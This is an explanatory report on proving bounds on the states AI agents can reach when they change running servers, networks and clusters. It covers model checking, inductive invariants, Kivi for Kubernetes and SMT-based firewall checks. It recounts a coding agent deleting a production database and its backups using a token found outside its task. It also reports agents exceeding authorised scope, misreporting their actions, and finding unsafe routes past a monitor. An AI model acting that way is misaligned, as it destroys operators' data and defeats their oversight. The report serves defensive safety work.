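# Formal guarantees on the states AI agents can reach when they change running infrastructure

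## What does it mean to guarantee the states an agent can reach?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification, a formal written statement of what counts as safe or finished. The systems in this report are servers, databases and networks that people depend on while they run. Increasingly, AI agents patch, scale, reroute or repair them. An agent here is a program, driven by a learned model, that chooses and issues changes to a running system. Can anyone prove, before an agent starts work, which states it could bring the system into and whether its changes will end in a good one?

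### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day.

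As he tells it, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers try things out. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to Railway. It searched for one, found it in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single command, volumeDelete. The volume held the production data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

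Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it was an account token, the broadest kind, as Railway's head of solutions, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirmed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Under the rules in Railway's *Public API*, an account token can perform any action open to its owner, across all the owner's resources and workspaces. A version of Railway's *Public API Reference* from before the incident also describes project tokens, which work in a single environment, so Crane overstated his case when he complained that Railway had no narrower tokens. A project token for staging could not have authenticated a command to production. His complaint was more accurate about operations, because none of the token types on that page restricts which operations it allows. Crane could not have picked a token that edits domains but cannot delete storage.

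The deletion also removed the backups. Railway's documentation page *Backups* includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", and Crane concluded that the backups were stored inside the volume. Abdelwahab says that a cascading delete made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, and Abdelwahab says it recovered all of it.

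Railway confirms the command, the token on the user's machine, the token's scope and the immediate deletion. Crane is the only source for the credential mismatch, the token's original purpose, the nine seconds and the safety rules in the project's configuration. He is also the only source for the written "confession" that made the story famous, in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline and used the final state of files and databases to decide whether harm occurred. They did not count the agent's own report, because agents in several of the original incidents had misreported their actions.

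The rule about destructive actions quoted in the confession concerns git, the tool that tracks versions of source code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so read literally, the rule didn't forbid the deletion.

Even if the rule had been perfectly worded, the token would still have been on the disk and the command would still have worked. The model processes a written instruction before it picks an action, so the instruction may well make a deletion less likely. But Railway's servers never receive that instruction, and they would have carried out the same command regardless. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses the case as an insurance loss, therefore puts the remedy outside the prompt. It argues that control would improve only if production credentials, deletion commands and backups were technically out of the agent's reach or needed independent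 approval, and if the provider kept the backups where the same deletion could not remove them.

The same exposure can exist without any loss. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off the approval prompts on their coding agents, on machines with credentials that could reach production databases. Two of the agents issued commands to delete a table in production. Both tables were scratch copies that the developer meant to rebuild, no production data was lost, and the company did not treat the events as security incidents. On a different task, an agent could have deleted a table that the company needed. Agents at both companies could reach a state in which production data was lost, but only one company's agent reached it.

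### States, transitions and the reachable set

To prove anything about the states an agent can reach, an engineer first has to write a model of the system. A *state* is everything the model records about the system at one moment, including its configuration (the settings for how it should run) and how it is actually running, such as which machines are up. A *transition* is one step from a state to the next, caused by the agent, another program or a failure.

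Let *I* be the set of starting states, *A* the set of actions, and *T* the set of transitions. A transition (*s*, *a*, *s*′) means that action *a* can lead from state *s* to state *s*′. Crashes and steps taken by other programs also count as actions. A state is *reachable* if a finite sequence of transitions in *T* leads to it from a state in *I*. The sequence can be empty, so every starting state is reachable. The reachable set is the set of all reachable states, which is also the smallest set that contains *I* and that no transition leaves.

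The definition doesn't involve probability, so a state that an agent enters once in a million runs is as reachable as one it enters every day. In a simple model of PocketOS, the agent could reach the state "production data deleted" in two transitions, by finding the token and then sending the command. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action. A policy can only choose among the available transitions, so a bound on the whole reachable set holds for every policy.

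The definition also covers every route to a state. Railway's dashboard held a deletion for 48 hours so that the user could undo it, but its API, the interface for programs, deleted immediately. The delay protected dashboard users, but immediate loss was still reachable through the API. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to API deletions, so they now lead to a recoverable state first.

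*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents built on language models. In one of those studies, on agents that handle transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers warn that this result comes from a single study and needs replication. It is logically unsurprising, though, because blocking an action removes only some transitions, and a bad state stays reachable as long as one path to it remains.

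The most familiar kind of claim to prove about the reachable set is a *safety property*, meaning that something bad never happens. One finite run is enough to refute it, as happened at PocketOS. A *liveness property* means that something good eventually happens, and no finite run can refute it because the good thing might still happen at the next step. An *invariant* is a condition that holds in every reachable state, so proving one establishes a safety property for all runs. *Safe termination* means that the change stops after finitely many steps in a state that satisfies the specification.

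### Three replicas

These ideas can be checked by hand in a small example. A service runs as three replicas, which are copies of the same program that share the work. Each replica is old (running the old version), new (running the new version) or down. All three start old, and an agent must upgrade them. Its only actions are to stop a running replica and to start a stopped one in either version. The service is safe while at least two replicas are running.

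Three replicas with three conditions each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. They sort by how many replicas are down:

| Replicas down | Number of states | Safe? | Reachable without a guard | Reachable with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | yes | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | yes | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | no | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 20 safe, 7 unsafe | 27 | 20 |

An unrestricted agent can reach all 27 states, because it can stop all three replicas and then leave each one stopped or start it in either version.

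A *guard* is a check outside the agent that blocks an action unless a stated condition holds. In this example, the guard allows a stop only while all three replicas are running, so a stop always leaves two. A start adds a running replica. Since three replicas are running at the beginning, no sequence of actions, however long, can bring the number below two, and "at least two are running" is an invariant. The guard makes the seven unsafe states unreachable. All 20 safe states remain reachable, because the agent can still take replicas down one at a time and bring each back in either version.

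The count of 20 assumes that replicas go down only when the agent stops them. If the transitions also include a replica crashing by itself, all 27 states are reachable again, even with the guard. The guard then guarantees only that a stop by the agent is never the step that takes the service below two replicas.

Proving a bound on the states an agent can reach does not prove that every change it makes will reach its goal, or vice versa. The guard in the example provides only the bound. An agent behind it could stop replica one, start it again in the old version, and repeat this forever without leaving the safe states or upgrading anything. An unguarded agent could stop all three replicas and start them all in the new version, completing the upgrade in six steps but taking the whole service offline along the way.

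### What a proof adds to tests, rates and instructions

Suppose an engineer tests the unguarded service by having the agent upgrade the replicas one after another. The run goes through seven states, from all old to all new, and at least two replicas are running in each, so the test passes. It would pass with the guard too, so the engineer cannot tell from the result whether the service has seven reachable unsafe states or none. The three-step argument above covers every run the model permits, not just the one tested.

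Many tests together can show how often agents cause harm. For nearly every incident they studied, Wang and colleagues built a version containing the hazard blamed in the original report and a matched control without it, then ran agents on both. One pair copies the case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database. The project's own tests wipe the production database in the incident version and use a temporary one in the control. Across 108 such replications, agents built on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, compared with at most 1% of control runs.

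Test runs without harm do not guarantee that an agent cannot reach a harmful state. In 51 replications by Wang and colleagues, none of the five models caused harm in the main runs. With zero harmful runs out of *n*, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval they use is about 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), or roughly 20% after 15 clean runs and 11% after 30. Lowering it to 1% takes about 380 clean runs, and no number of them lowers it to zero. When Wang and colleagues ran older or weaker models in the same 51 replications, without changing the set-up, the harm occurred in 23 of them. In those 23, the harmful state had been reachable all along, although the newer models did not reach it in the observed runs.

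Their design even contains a reachability claim, that a control is valid only if no policy can cause the harm in it. They check this with scripted and deliberately reckless agents, which is sensible but tests only a sample of the possible policies. Controls did produce harm in 6 of the replications.

A low rate of misaligned behaviour is worth having, but it doesn't rule out a disaster. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the assessment published with the model, Anthropic reported an overall rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as its predecessor's, with some increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings". The PocketOS deletion is consistent with that report, because even at a low rate, a bad run can be expected given enough runs.

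Instructions can make an agent much less likely to overstep, but they don't change what it is able to do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless tasks such as tidying a folder and counted the runs in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by deleting the only copy of some credentials. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without a paragraph in the prompt spelling out the authorised scope, and in 0.0% of runs on the same scenarios with it. An agent given that paragraph could still have deleted the file. Instructions also don't work this well in every setting. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a rule in the prompt forbade agents to message one another, but 39 of the 50 agents that lacked a key they needed (78%) posted on a shared board anyway. Nobody could have predicted this difference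 from the wording of the two instructions.

Proofs like the one the three-replica guard allows are still rare for real agents. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's entire task. They frame the problem as checking a plan, where the agent produces a finite sequence of actions and a verifier decides whether that sequence satisfies the property. This is hard when a language model generates the plan partly at random and may keep extending it. The reachable set can be bounded without the plan, but this requires a correct list of the transitions, which is long for a live system with thousands of parts.

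## How are reachable states computed, and when are there too many?

Once an engineer has specified the starting states *I* and the transitions *T*, a program can compute the reachable states. Model checking automatically searches a system model and either proves a property or returns a run that breaks it. For a safety property, the simplest method is to check every reachable state.

### Searching state by state

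The search starts by checking each state in *I* against the property, then follows every transition out of those states. It skips states it has already visited. It checks each new state, records which state led to it and queues it for the next round. If a state breaks the property, the program traces these records back to a starting state and prints the path as a counterexample. If a round finds no new states, the visited states are the reachable set and the property holds in all of them. With finitely many states, the search always ends in one of these two ways.

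In symbols, *R*₀ = *I*, and *R*ᵢ₊₁ consists of *R*ᵢ and every *s*′ such that *T* contains (*s*, *a*, *s*′) for some *s* in *R*ᵢ and some *a*. The search stops when *R*ᵢ₊₁ = *R*ᵢ.

In the three-replica service, O, N and D stand for a replica that is old, new or down. Round 0 contains only OOO. In round 1, the agent can stop any one replica, which gives DOO, ODO or OOD. From DOO, with the guard in place, the agent can only start replica one again. Starting it in the old version gives OOO, which the search has already visited, and starting it in the new version gives NOO. Without the guard, the agent could also stop replica two and reach DDO, where only one replica is running. The search would find this state in round 2 and print the two-step path of stopping replica one and then replica two.

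| Round | New states with the guard | What they contain | New states without the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | three old | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | one down, two old | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | one new, two old | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | one down, one new, one old | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | two new, one old | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | one down, two new | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | three new | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | | 0 |
| Total | 20 | | 27 |

For the last column, the search continues past the first violation to get the full count. With the guard, the search follows 48 transitions to find 20 states, because most transitions lead back to states it has already visited.

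Searching in rounds like this is called breadth-first search, and it always finds a shortest counterexample. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes before backing up, so its counterexamples can be much longer.

TLC, the standard model checker for the specification language TLA+, can run the breadth-first version on models of real software. In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote TLA+ models of 48 existing systems, and TLC then searched the models. For one module of CometBFT, a program that keeps copies of a blockchain in agreement, TLC generated 1.9 billion states, of which 393 million were distinct.

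### Formulas in place of lists

A symbolic model checker represents a set of states as a logical formula instead of listing them. For example, "at most one replica is down" describes all 20 states that the guarded service can reach. The checker computes a formula for the states one transition away, joins the two formulas and repeats until the result covers no new states. A short formula can describe a huge set. With twenty replicas, "at most one is down" covers about 11.5 million states. But some sets have no short formula, and the intermediate formulas can become as unmanageable as a list of the states.

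Bounded model checking doesn't try to compute the whole reachable set. The engineer picks a number of steps *k*, and the checker builds a formula whose solutions are the runs of up to *k* steps that break the property *P* (leaving out the names of the actions):

*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (¬*P*(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬*P*(*s*ₖ))

An SMT solver then looks for a solution to decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Apalache, another checker for TLA+, works this way. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) treats Apalache as a complement to TLC, which is good at exhaustively searching for bugs in small, finite instances.

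For the service without a guard, the formula has no solution at *k* = 1 but has one at *k* = 2. An engineer who stopped at *k* = 1 would find no unsafe states, although the service can reach seven. Finding none proves the service safe only if every reachable state lies within *k* steps of the start. The last new state in the table appears in round 6, so *k* = 6 is enough for three replicas. Engineers rarely know a sufficient *k* for a live system in advance.

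The counterexamples that Cheng and colleagues found had a median length of 9 steps, and 90% had 18 or fewer. Many bugs therefore lie at a modest depth, but a search that stopped at 9 steps could have missed up to half of the bugs they found. Of the 200 bugs that model checking exposed in their study, breadth-first search found 187, and the other 13 turned up only when TLC sampled long random runs instead.

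### Proof by induction

An inductive invariant is a condition that holds in every starting state and still holds after any transition from a state where it held. By induction, it holds in every reachable state, however long the run. Proving this requires checking only the starting states and single transitions, so there is no need to list the reachable states.

"At least two replicas are running" passes both checks for the guarded service. The same argument works for any number of replicas, *n*. If the guard allows a stop only while all *n* are running, then "at least *n* − 1 are running" is inductive.

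A condition can hold in every reachable state and still fail the second check. Suppose the guard reads a stored count instead of inspecting the replicas. The count starts at three, falls by one with each stop and rises by one with each start, and the guard allows a stop only while the count is three. The count is correct in every reachable state, so at least two replicas are running in each one. But the check also covers states that no run reaches, such as one with two replicas running and a count of three. The guard would allow a stop there, leaving one replica running, so the condition is not inductive.

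The usual fix is to strengthen the condition to "at least two replicas are running, and the count equals the number running", which excludes the problem state. A stop now requires that three replicas are actually running, and it lowers both numbers to two, while a start raises both. The stronger condition is therefore inductive, and it implies the one the engineer wanted.

Finding such a strengthening is often the hard part. An algorithm called IC3 builds one up by excluding states that could lead to a violation, and *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* combines IC3 with language models. A language model can safely suggest conditions because a wrong suggestion fails one of the two checks and only wastes time.

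With *k*-induction, the engineer keeps the original condition but checks it over longer sequences of states. The condition must hold in the first *k* states of every run, which bounded model checking can establish. Whenever it holds in *k* consecutive states, it must also hold in the next. For the stored count, *k* = 2 is enough. The only state that satisfies the condition but can lead to a violation has two replicas running and a count of three. A stop can lead to that state only from a count of four, where the guard blocks stops. A start can lead to it only from a state with one replica running, which already violates the condition. The condition therefore cannot hold in two consecutive states and fail in the next.

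If the model also has a step that changes nothing, such as the agent reading a log, the troublesome state can repeat any number of times and the proof fails for every *k*. Checkers avoid this by requiring the *k* states to differ from one another. This misses no violations, because any run to a bad state has a version without repeats. In a finite system, *k*-induction then proves every true invariant for some *k*, but that *k* may be too large to be practical.

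### State-space explosion

Each additional replica multiplies the number of states by three, so twenty replicas have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states. A checker that handled a million states a second would need about an hour to check twenty replicas and about 385,000 years to check forty. This exponential growth with the number of components is called state-space explosion.

A model of twenty replicas with three conditions each is still very simple. Distinguishing a replica that crashed from one that the agent stopped gives each replica four conditions and raises the total to 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion states. The system may also run several controllers, conventional programs that keep moving its actual state towards its declared, desired state. Three controllers that can each be at any of five stages of their work multiply the total by 125, to about 137 trillion. Ten messages in transit can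 arrive in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and the search has to treat the outcomes as separate states wherever the order changes the result.

Engineers can't simply leave those orders out, because some bugs depend on them. Cheng and colleagues found one in SONiC, an operating system for network switches in data centres. Two switches synchronise through a handshake. If one receives another synchronisation request after the handshake finishes, the program advances one stage too far, into an error state, and the switches stop coordinating until the connection resets. SONiC's tests never produced that order of messages.

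Even a small setup can have too many states to search. ZooKeeper is a service that other distributed programs use to coordinate and to store shared settings. Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, report that TLC could not finish searching ZooKeeper's official TLA+ system model in ten days, with only three servers, three transactions, and at most three crashes and three network partitions (breaks in the connection between servers). The model even left out concurrency between threads within a server.

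Incomplete searches can still find bugs. *Leveraging TLA+ Specifications to Improve the Reliability of the ZooKeeper Coordination Service* (2023) used at most five servers, 24 hours and 100 GB of disk space, and found two violations in a preliminary version of the protocol model. The five-server limit relies on the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most errors show up in small instances.

### Making the search smaller

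If the twenty replicas are interchangeable, it doesn't matter which of them are down. The checker can then describe a state with three counts (old, new and down) that add up to 20, which gives 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 states. With forty replicas there are 861. This use of symmetry doesn't change the result as long as both the transitions and the property treat all replicas alike. If ten replicas run on one type of machine and ten on another, and the type matters, the checker has to count each group separately, which gives 66 × 66 = 4,356 states. If the specification requires replica one in particular to stay up, the checker has to track that replica by itself.

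Partial-order reduction removes redundant orders. If two actions lead to the same state in either order, and neither blocks nor enables the other, the search may need to follow only one order. Ten independent actions can pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, but any single order passes through only 11. Skipping the other states is valid only if the property doesn't depend on them. Adding a guard can also make independent actions dependent. The agent can stop replicas one and two in either order with the same result until the guard is added, after which stopping one blocks stopping the other, so the checker has to try stopping each one first.

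Abstraction shrinks the model by leaving out detail. The smaller model is an over-approximation if it has a counterpart for every real transition, though it may also have transitions that the real system lacks. Its reachable set then covers every state the real system can reach. If that set contains no bad state, this proves that the real system can't reach one either. If it does contain one, the alarm may be false, because the path to the bad state may use a transition that the real system lacks.

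For the original guarded service, a model that records only how many replicas are down has two reachable states, "none" and "one", and the proof carries over to all 20. For the version with the stored count, a model that omits the count gives a false alarm, which disappears when the count is restored. Without the count, the model lacks the information to determine whether the guard would allow a stop while two replicas are running, so it has to permit the stop to cover every case.

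An under-approximation leaves out some real behaviour. Any violation found in it is real, but finding none does not rule out violations in the behaviour left out. Cheng and colleagues do this deliberately, using agents to cut a full model down to scenarios, for instance by setting the number of crashes to zero or replacing a leader election with one step. Any violation in a scenario is also a violation in the full model.

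Handwritten models often omit states that the software reaches and include states that it never reaches. Ouyang and colleagues point out that missing transitions in a model can cause both errors. An engineer then can't fully trust a reported violation or a result that finds none. Cheng and colleagues tried to reproduce each violation in the running code, and 47.5% were real bugs. Another 48.8% led them to correct the model or the property. They say their method gives no formal guarantee, because the agents may have left something out of the model.

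A model that merges several steps into one can easily miss behaviour of the real system. In October 2025, a fault in the automation that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, started an outage that lasted about fourteen and a half hours, by the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) models the fault as a planner that issues address plans and two "enactors" that pick up a plan, apply it and delete plans that are too old. The first TLA+ version, which ChatGPT translated from an existing model, treated an enactor's work as a single step, and no error could occur in it.

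With three separate steps, the model has a path to failure. Enactor one picks up a plan and stalls while enactor two applies newer ones. Enactor one then resumes and applies its old plan. Enactor two's clean-up deletes that plan as outdated, although it is now active.

Compositional proof checks each component separately instead of building the combined model. Five components with 1,000 states each have up to 10¹⁵ combined states, but checking them one at a time covers only 5,000. Each check needs an assumption about how the other components behave, and someone has to prove that assumption too. For the stored count, one proof could show that the guard keeps two replicas running if the count is right, and another that the count is always right. If some other program can stop a replica without updating the count, the count may be wrong, so the first proof, though still valid, no longer applies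 to the service.

Ouyang and colleagues combined abstraction and composition for ZooKeeper. They modelled the module under study in detail and the others coarsely, keeping every action in the coarse models whose effects other modules can see. This made it practical to model the concurrency that the official model had left out. They found six severe bugs and checked the fixes.

### Kivi and Kubernetes

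Kubernetes is the most popular open-source system for running services across a cluster of machines. Its controllers include a scheduler that assigns pods (replicas of a service) to nodes (machines), an autoscaler that changes the number of pods, and a descheduler that evicts badly placed ones. They all act on the same pods, and no single program decides what the whole cluster should look like. An agent that edits a Kubernetes configuration triggers these controllers, so the reachable states depend on them as well as on the agent.

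Checking only what has already happened is one way to avoid state explosion. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (Silaş and Crăciun, 2026) compares behaviour inferred from a cluster's audit logs with a TLA+ specification, mainly to detect violations of the rules that separate customers who share the cluster. Because the check covers one recorded history, it can detect a violation in that history but can't show that no violation is reachable.

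*Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2024) searches ahead instead. It takes a cluster's configuration and a list of properties, builds a model and passes it to SPIN, a model checker that uses depth-first search. The model contains six controllers: the scheduler, the descheduler, the pod autoscaler and the controllers that manage deployments, nodes and the pods on each node. It also contains events such as node failures, maintenance, new deployments and changes in processor load. SPIN explores the orders in which the controllers can act and the events can occur.

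To keep the search manageable, Liu and colleagues wrote a much smaller model than the real code, cutting the scheduler from 3,826 lines to 783. The model treats each pass of a controller as one indivisible step, so it misses failures in the middle of a pass, as ChatGPT's version of the DynamoDB model did. It also omits user requests, error handling, faults in the controllers themselves, pod priorities and the time a pod gets to shut down. It leaves out the pod disruption budget too, a Kubernetes rule that limits how many pods planned operations may take down at once. That rule is close to the guard in the three-replica example, so Kivi could not check the guard without an extension.

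Kivi checks the smallest cluster first and then larger ones, in every combination of node and pod numbers up to a limit. To set the limit, the team took eight documented failures and looked for the smallest cluster in which each occurs:

| Failure | Size in the original report | Smallest size found | Endless cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pods use a lot of processor time while starting, so the autoscaler adds pods up to the maximum | over 150 pods | 1 node, 3 pods | no |
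| A configuration update omits the number of replicas, which falls to one | 3 pods | 1 node, 2 pods | no |
| Two rules for spreading pods leave no place for the sixth | 3 nodes, 6 pods | 3 nodes, 6 pods | no |
| The scheduler keeps putting demanding pods on the same node, which crashes | unknown | 2 nodes, 5 pods | yes |
| The descheduler evicts duplicate pods, and the scheduler puts them back | 5 nodes, 10 pods | 2 nodes, 4 pods | yes |
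| Maintenance leaves pods unevenly spread, then a node fails | 3 nodes, 3 pods | 2 nodes, 2 pods | no |
| The configuration ties a pod to a node that evicts it | 5 pods | 1 node, 1 pod | yes |
| The descheduler enforces a spreading rule that the scheduler treats as a preference | 5 nodes, at least 10 pods | 3 nodes, 6 pods | yes |

Two rules that are each reasonable alone together leave nowhere to put the sixth pod, and the case is small enough to check by hand. Nodes one and two are in one zone and node three is in another. Pod counts may differ by at most one between nodes and at most one between zones. After five pods, the nodes hold 2, 1 and 2. Putting the sixth pod on node two gives the zones 4 and 2, which breaks the zone rule. Putting it on node one or node three gives that node three pods while node two has one, which breaks the node rule.

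In the last case, the cluster never settles. The scheduler can't satisfy all its spreading preferences, so it places the pods as well as it can. The descheduler applies the same preferences as strict rules and evicts some pods. The deployment controller creates replacements, the scheduler places them as before, and the cycle repeats.

This kind of oscillation violates a liveness property, so a counterexample in a finite model is a path that leads into a loop. SPIN normally reports a loop only when every global variable returns to an earlier value, and Liu and colleagues found this check slow. Kivi instead tracks a few relevant variables and reports a problem when eviction and redeployment alternate three times in a row. Three repetitions don't prove that the cycle will last forever, because other parts of the state may still be changing. Proving that controllers eventually settle is a separate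 question.

Kivi found the expected violation in all eight cases and reported none in the corrected versions. The team reproduced seven of the cases on a real cluster, and in five of those the order of events matched Kivi's counterexample completely. The autoscaler case had the lowest match, at 81.6%, partly because the model leaves out a delay that the real autoscaler applies before it removes pods. While studying two of the oscillations, the team found two new bugs in the descheduler. It evaluates spreading rules one at a time even when they conflict, and it counts nodes that are already full as available.

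On a laptop, most cases took under 100 seconds and all took under 25 minutes. Without the strategy of starting small, the three cases tested ran past 10,000 seconds at 50 nodes or fewer. A single run at one fixed size takes only seconds, even with 100 nodes, so most of the total time comes from the number of different sizes to check. That number grows exponentially when there are several types of node or deployment, and two of the eight cases already required 1,764 combinations.

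A clean result for small clusters may well hold for large ones, because Kubernetes creates the pods in a deployment from one template, so most of the complexity is in the configuration, which doesn't grow with the cluster. None of the eight failures needed more than three nodes or more than three pods per node, and Liu and colleagues doubled both figures to set their limit. But they then tested Kivi on the same eight failures, so that test could not have shown the limit to be too low. They describe their confidence in a clean result as empirical and accept that failures involving proportions or absolute numbers may appear only at large scale.

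Such failures are easy to construct. Suppose a guard lets up to 2% of replicas, rounded down, be unavailable at once, while the specification allows only one. With up to 99 replicas, the guard never permits more than one, so every check passes. With 100, it permits two, which violates the specification. Kivi would not report this violation at its default limit, which for a single type of node is 6 nodes and 36 pods.

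## Can a proposed configuration be proved safe before it goes live?

Kivi has to search many more states because several controllers can act in different orders. Many questions about a configuration don't depend on the order of events. For instance, whether a firewall lets a packet through depends only on the firewall's rules and the packet. If an agent submits its change as a file before anything runs, a program can check the finished configuration for every possible packet and reject the file if any packet breaks the specification.

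### A firewall with 281 trillion cases

A database server listens on port 5432. (A port is a number from 0 to 65,535 that directs incoming traffic to a particular program.) The firewall in front of the server has one rule, which lets the company's machines reach that port. Their addresses form the range 10.0.0.0/8, which is every address whose first 8 bits encode the number 10. The firewall blocks any traffic that no rule allows. The specification requires that no traffic from outside 10.0.0.0/8 reach port 5432.

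Someone asks an agent to open a new service to the public, and the agent proposes a second rule that allows traffic from any address to ports 5000 to 6000.

A source address has 32 bits and a port number has 16, so there are 2⁴⁸ combinations, about 281 trillion. Checking a million of them a second would take almost nine years. A solver instead receives a single formula that joins the configuration to the negation of the specification. Let *s* be the source address, *p* the port, and inside(*s*) the condition that the first 8 bits of *s* encode 10:

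[(inside(*s*) ∧ *p* = 5432) ∨ (5000 ≤ *p* ≤ 6000)] ∧ ¬inside(*s*) ∧ *p* = 5432

The square brackets hold the two rules, and the rest describes a forbidden case. Any solution is a packet that the firewall admits and the specification forbids. The solver might return *s* = 203.0.113.7 and *p* = 5432. This witness is easy to check because the address doesn't start with 10 and 5432 lies between 5000 and 6000.

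The agent can repair the configuration by splitting its rule in two, leaving out port 5432:

[(inside(*s*) ∧ *p* = 5432) ∨ (5000 ≤ *p* ≤ 5431) ∨ (5433 ≤ *p* ≤ 6000)] ∧ ¬inside(*s*) ∧ *p* = 5432

Now none of the 281 trillion cases satisfies the formula. The last condition fixes *p* at 5432, which excludes both of the agent's rules. Only the original rule is left, and it requires an inside address, while the specification's half of the formula requires an outside one.

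A solver avoids listing the cases in much the same way. Fixing the port rules out the other 65,535 ports at once, and the solver can ignore the last 24 bits of the address because no condition mentions them. Random testing can't rule out cases in groups like this. Before the repair, about 4.28 billion combinations, or one in 65,793, broke the specification, so a few hundred random packets would probably have missed them all.

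*Network Verification* (Bjørner, 2016) shows both kinds of answer with a smaller problem for Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research. The problem is to find numbers that satisfy *x*² + *y*² < 1 and *xy* > 0.1, and Z3 returns *x* = 1/8 and *y* = 7/8. If the second condition is changed to *xy* > 1, Z3 reports that no solution exists and gives a proof. A reader can confirm this by hand, since *x*² + *y*² is never less than 2*xy*.

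The agent could also have kept its wide rule and added one that blocks outside addresses from port 5432. If the firewall applies the first matching rule, the block has to come before the wide rule, and the formula has to encode each rule as applying only where no earlier rule matches.

Deleting every rule would also satisfy the specification, but it would cut the company off from its database. To prevent that, an engineer can require that every inside address can reach port 5432. The solver then also looks for an inside address that no rule admits to that port.

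Checks of this kind have run in Microsoft's Azure cloud for years. Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues (2016) argue in *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* that human effort and trial and error can't keep the rules of such large datacentres correct. According to Microsoft, their tool, SecGuru, replaced manual reviews of proposed updates to those rules. *Checking Firewall Equivalence with Z3* (ahelwer.ca, 2018) describes using the Z3 solver on a related Azure problem, whether two firewalls are equivalent, meaning that no packet is accepted by one and rejected by the other. Its author had expected little from a cutting-edge method, but writes that Z3 "effortlessly dispatched" the hardest technical problem of his career so far.

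### Whole networks

Most packets cross several devices. Each router forwards packets according to a table. Routers build these tables by exchanging messages, so an edit on one router can change the tables on others. To check an edit, a program first has to work out which tables the edit would produce.

Batfish, an open-source tool that many large companies use, analyzes a network's configuration before deployment. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes how it reads the configuration files, simulates the routing messages that devices exchange, and computes every forwarding table. Batfish then takes a set of packets at one point in the network and follows them along each link, keeping only those that the tables and filters let through. It repeats this until no device's set of packets grows, at which point it has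 found every packet that can reach each device from that point. Reachable states are computed with the same loop, using sets of states instead of sets of packets.

The first version of Batfish used Z3 for the final check, but Z3 was too slow for large networks. In 2018 the developers switched to binary decision diagrams, which test a packet's bits one at a time and merge branches that lead to the same result. For the firewall above, a diagram with 24 tests, eight on the address and sixteen on the port, represents all 4.28 billion forbidden combinations.

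Network size hardly affects the number of variables in these diagrams. Brown and colleagues tested Batfish on 11 real networks with 75 to 2,735 devices. Describing a packet took 261 variables, and no network needed more than six more. The analysis finished within minutes even on the largest network. Earlier, *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* reported many violations in the networks of two large universities, and the operators confirmed that most were configuration errors.

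A clean result from Batfish covers all packets but not all routing outcomes. In some networks, the final tables depend on which router's message arrives first. Batfish fixes an order to make repeated runs agree, so it checks only one of the possible outcomes. The original version also took the list of working links and the messages from neighbouring networks as inputs, so a result held only for those inputs. Minesweeper, a research tool from 2017, instead encodes the routing protocols in an SMT formula and treats failures and outside messages as unknowns. One query can cover many circumstances, but the formula is much harder to solve. Brown and colleagues chose decision diagrams partly because shortcuts based on a network's layout are hard to build into an SMT solver.

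Work on both approaches continues. *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) still calls Batfish state of the art, and uses an algebraic language to pose closely related questions about two of Batfish's tutorial networks, which have about 8,500 and 200,000 lines of routing information. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), an SMT-based tool checks whether one machine in a customer's virtual network can reach another. When no path exists, the tool finds one that would work if the customer changed certain settings, as Bayless, Backes and colleagues explain in *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*. An agent could use these changes as a repair plan, but opening a path can break a safety property, so the new configuration needs its own check.

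### Access policies at Amazon Web Services

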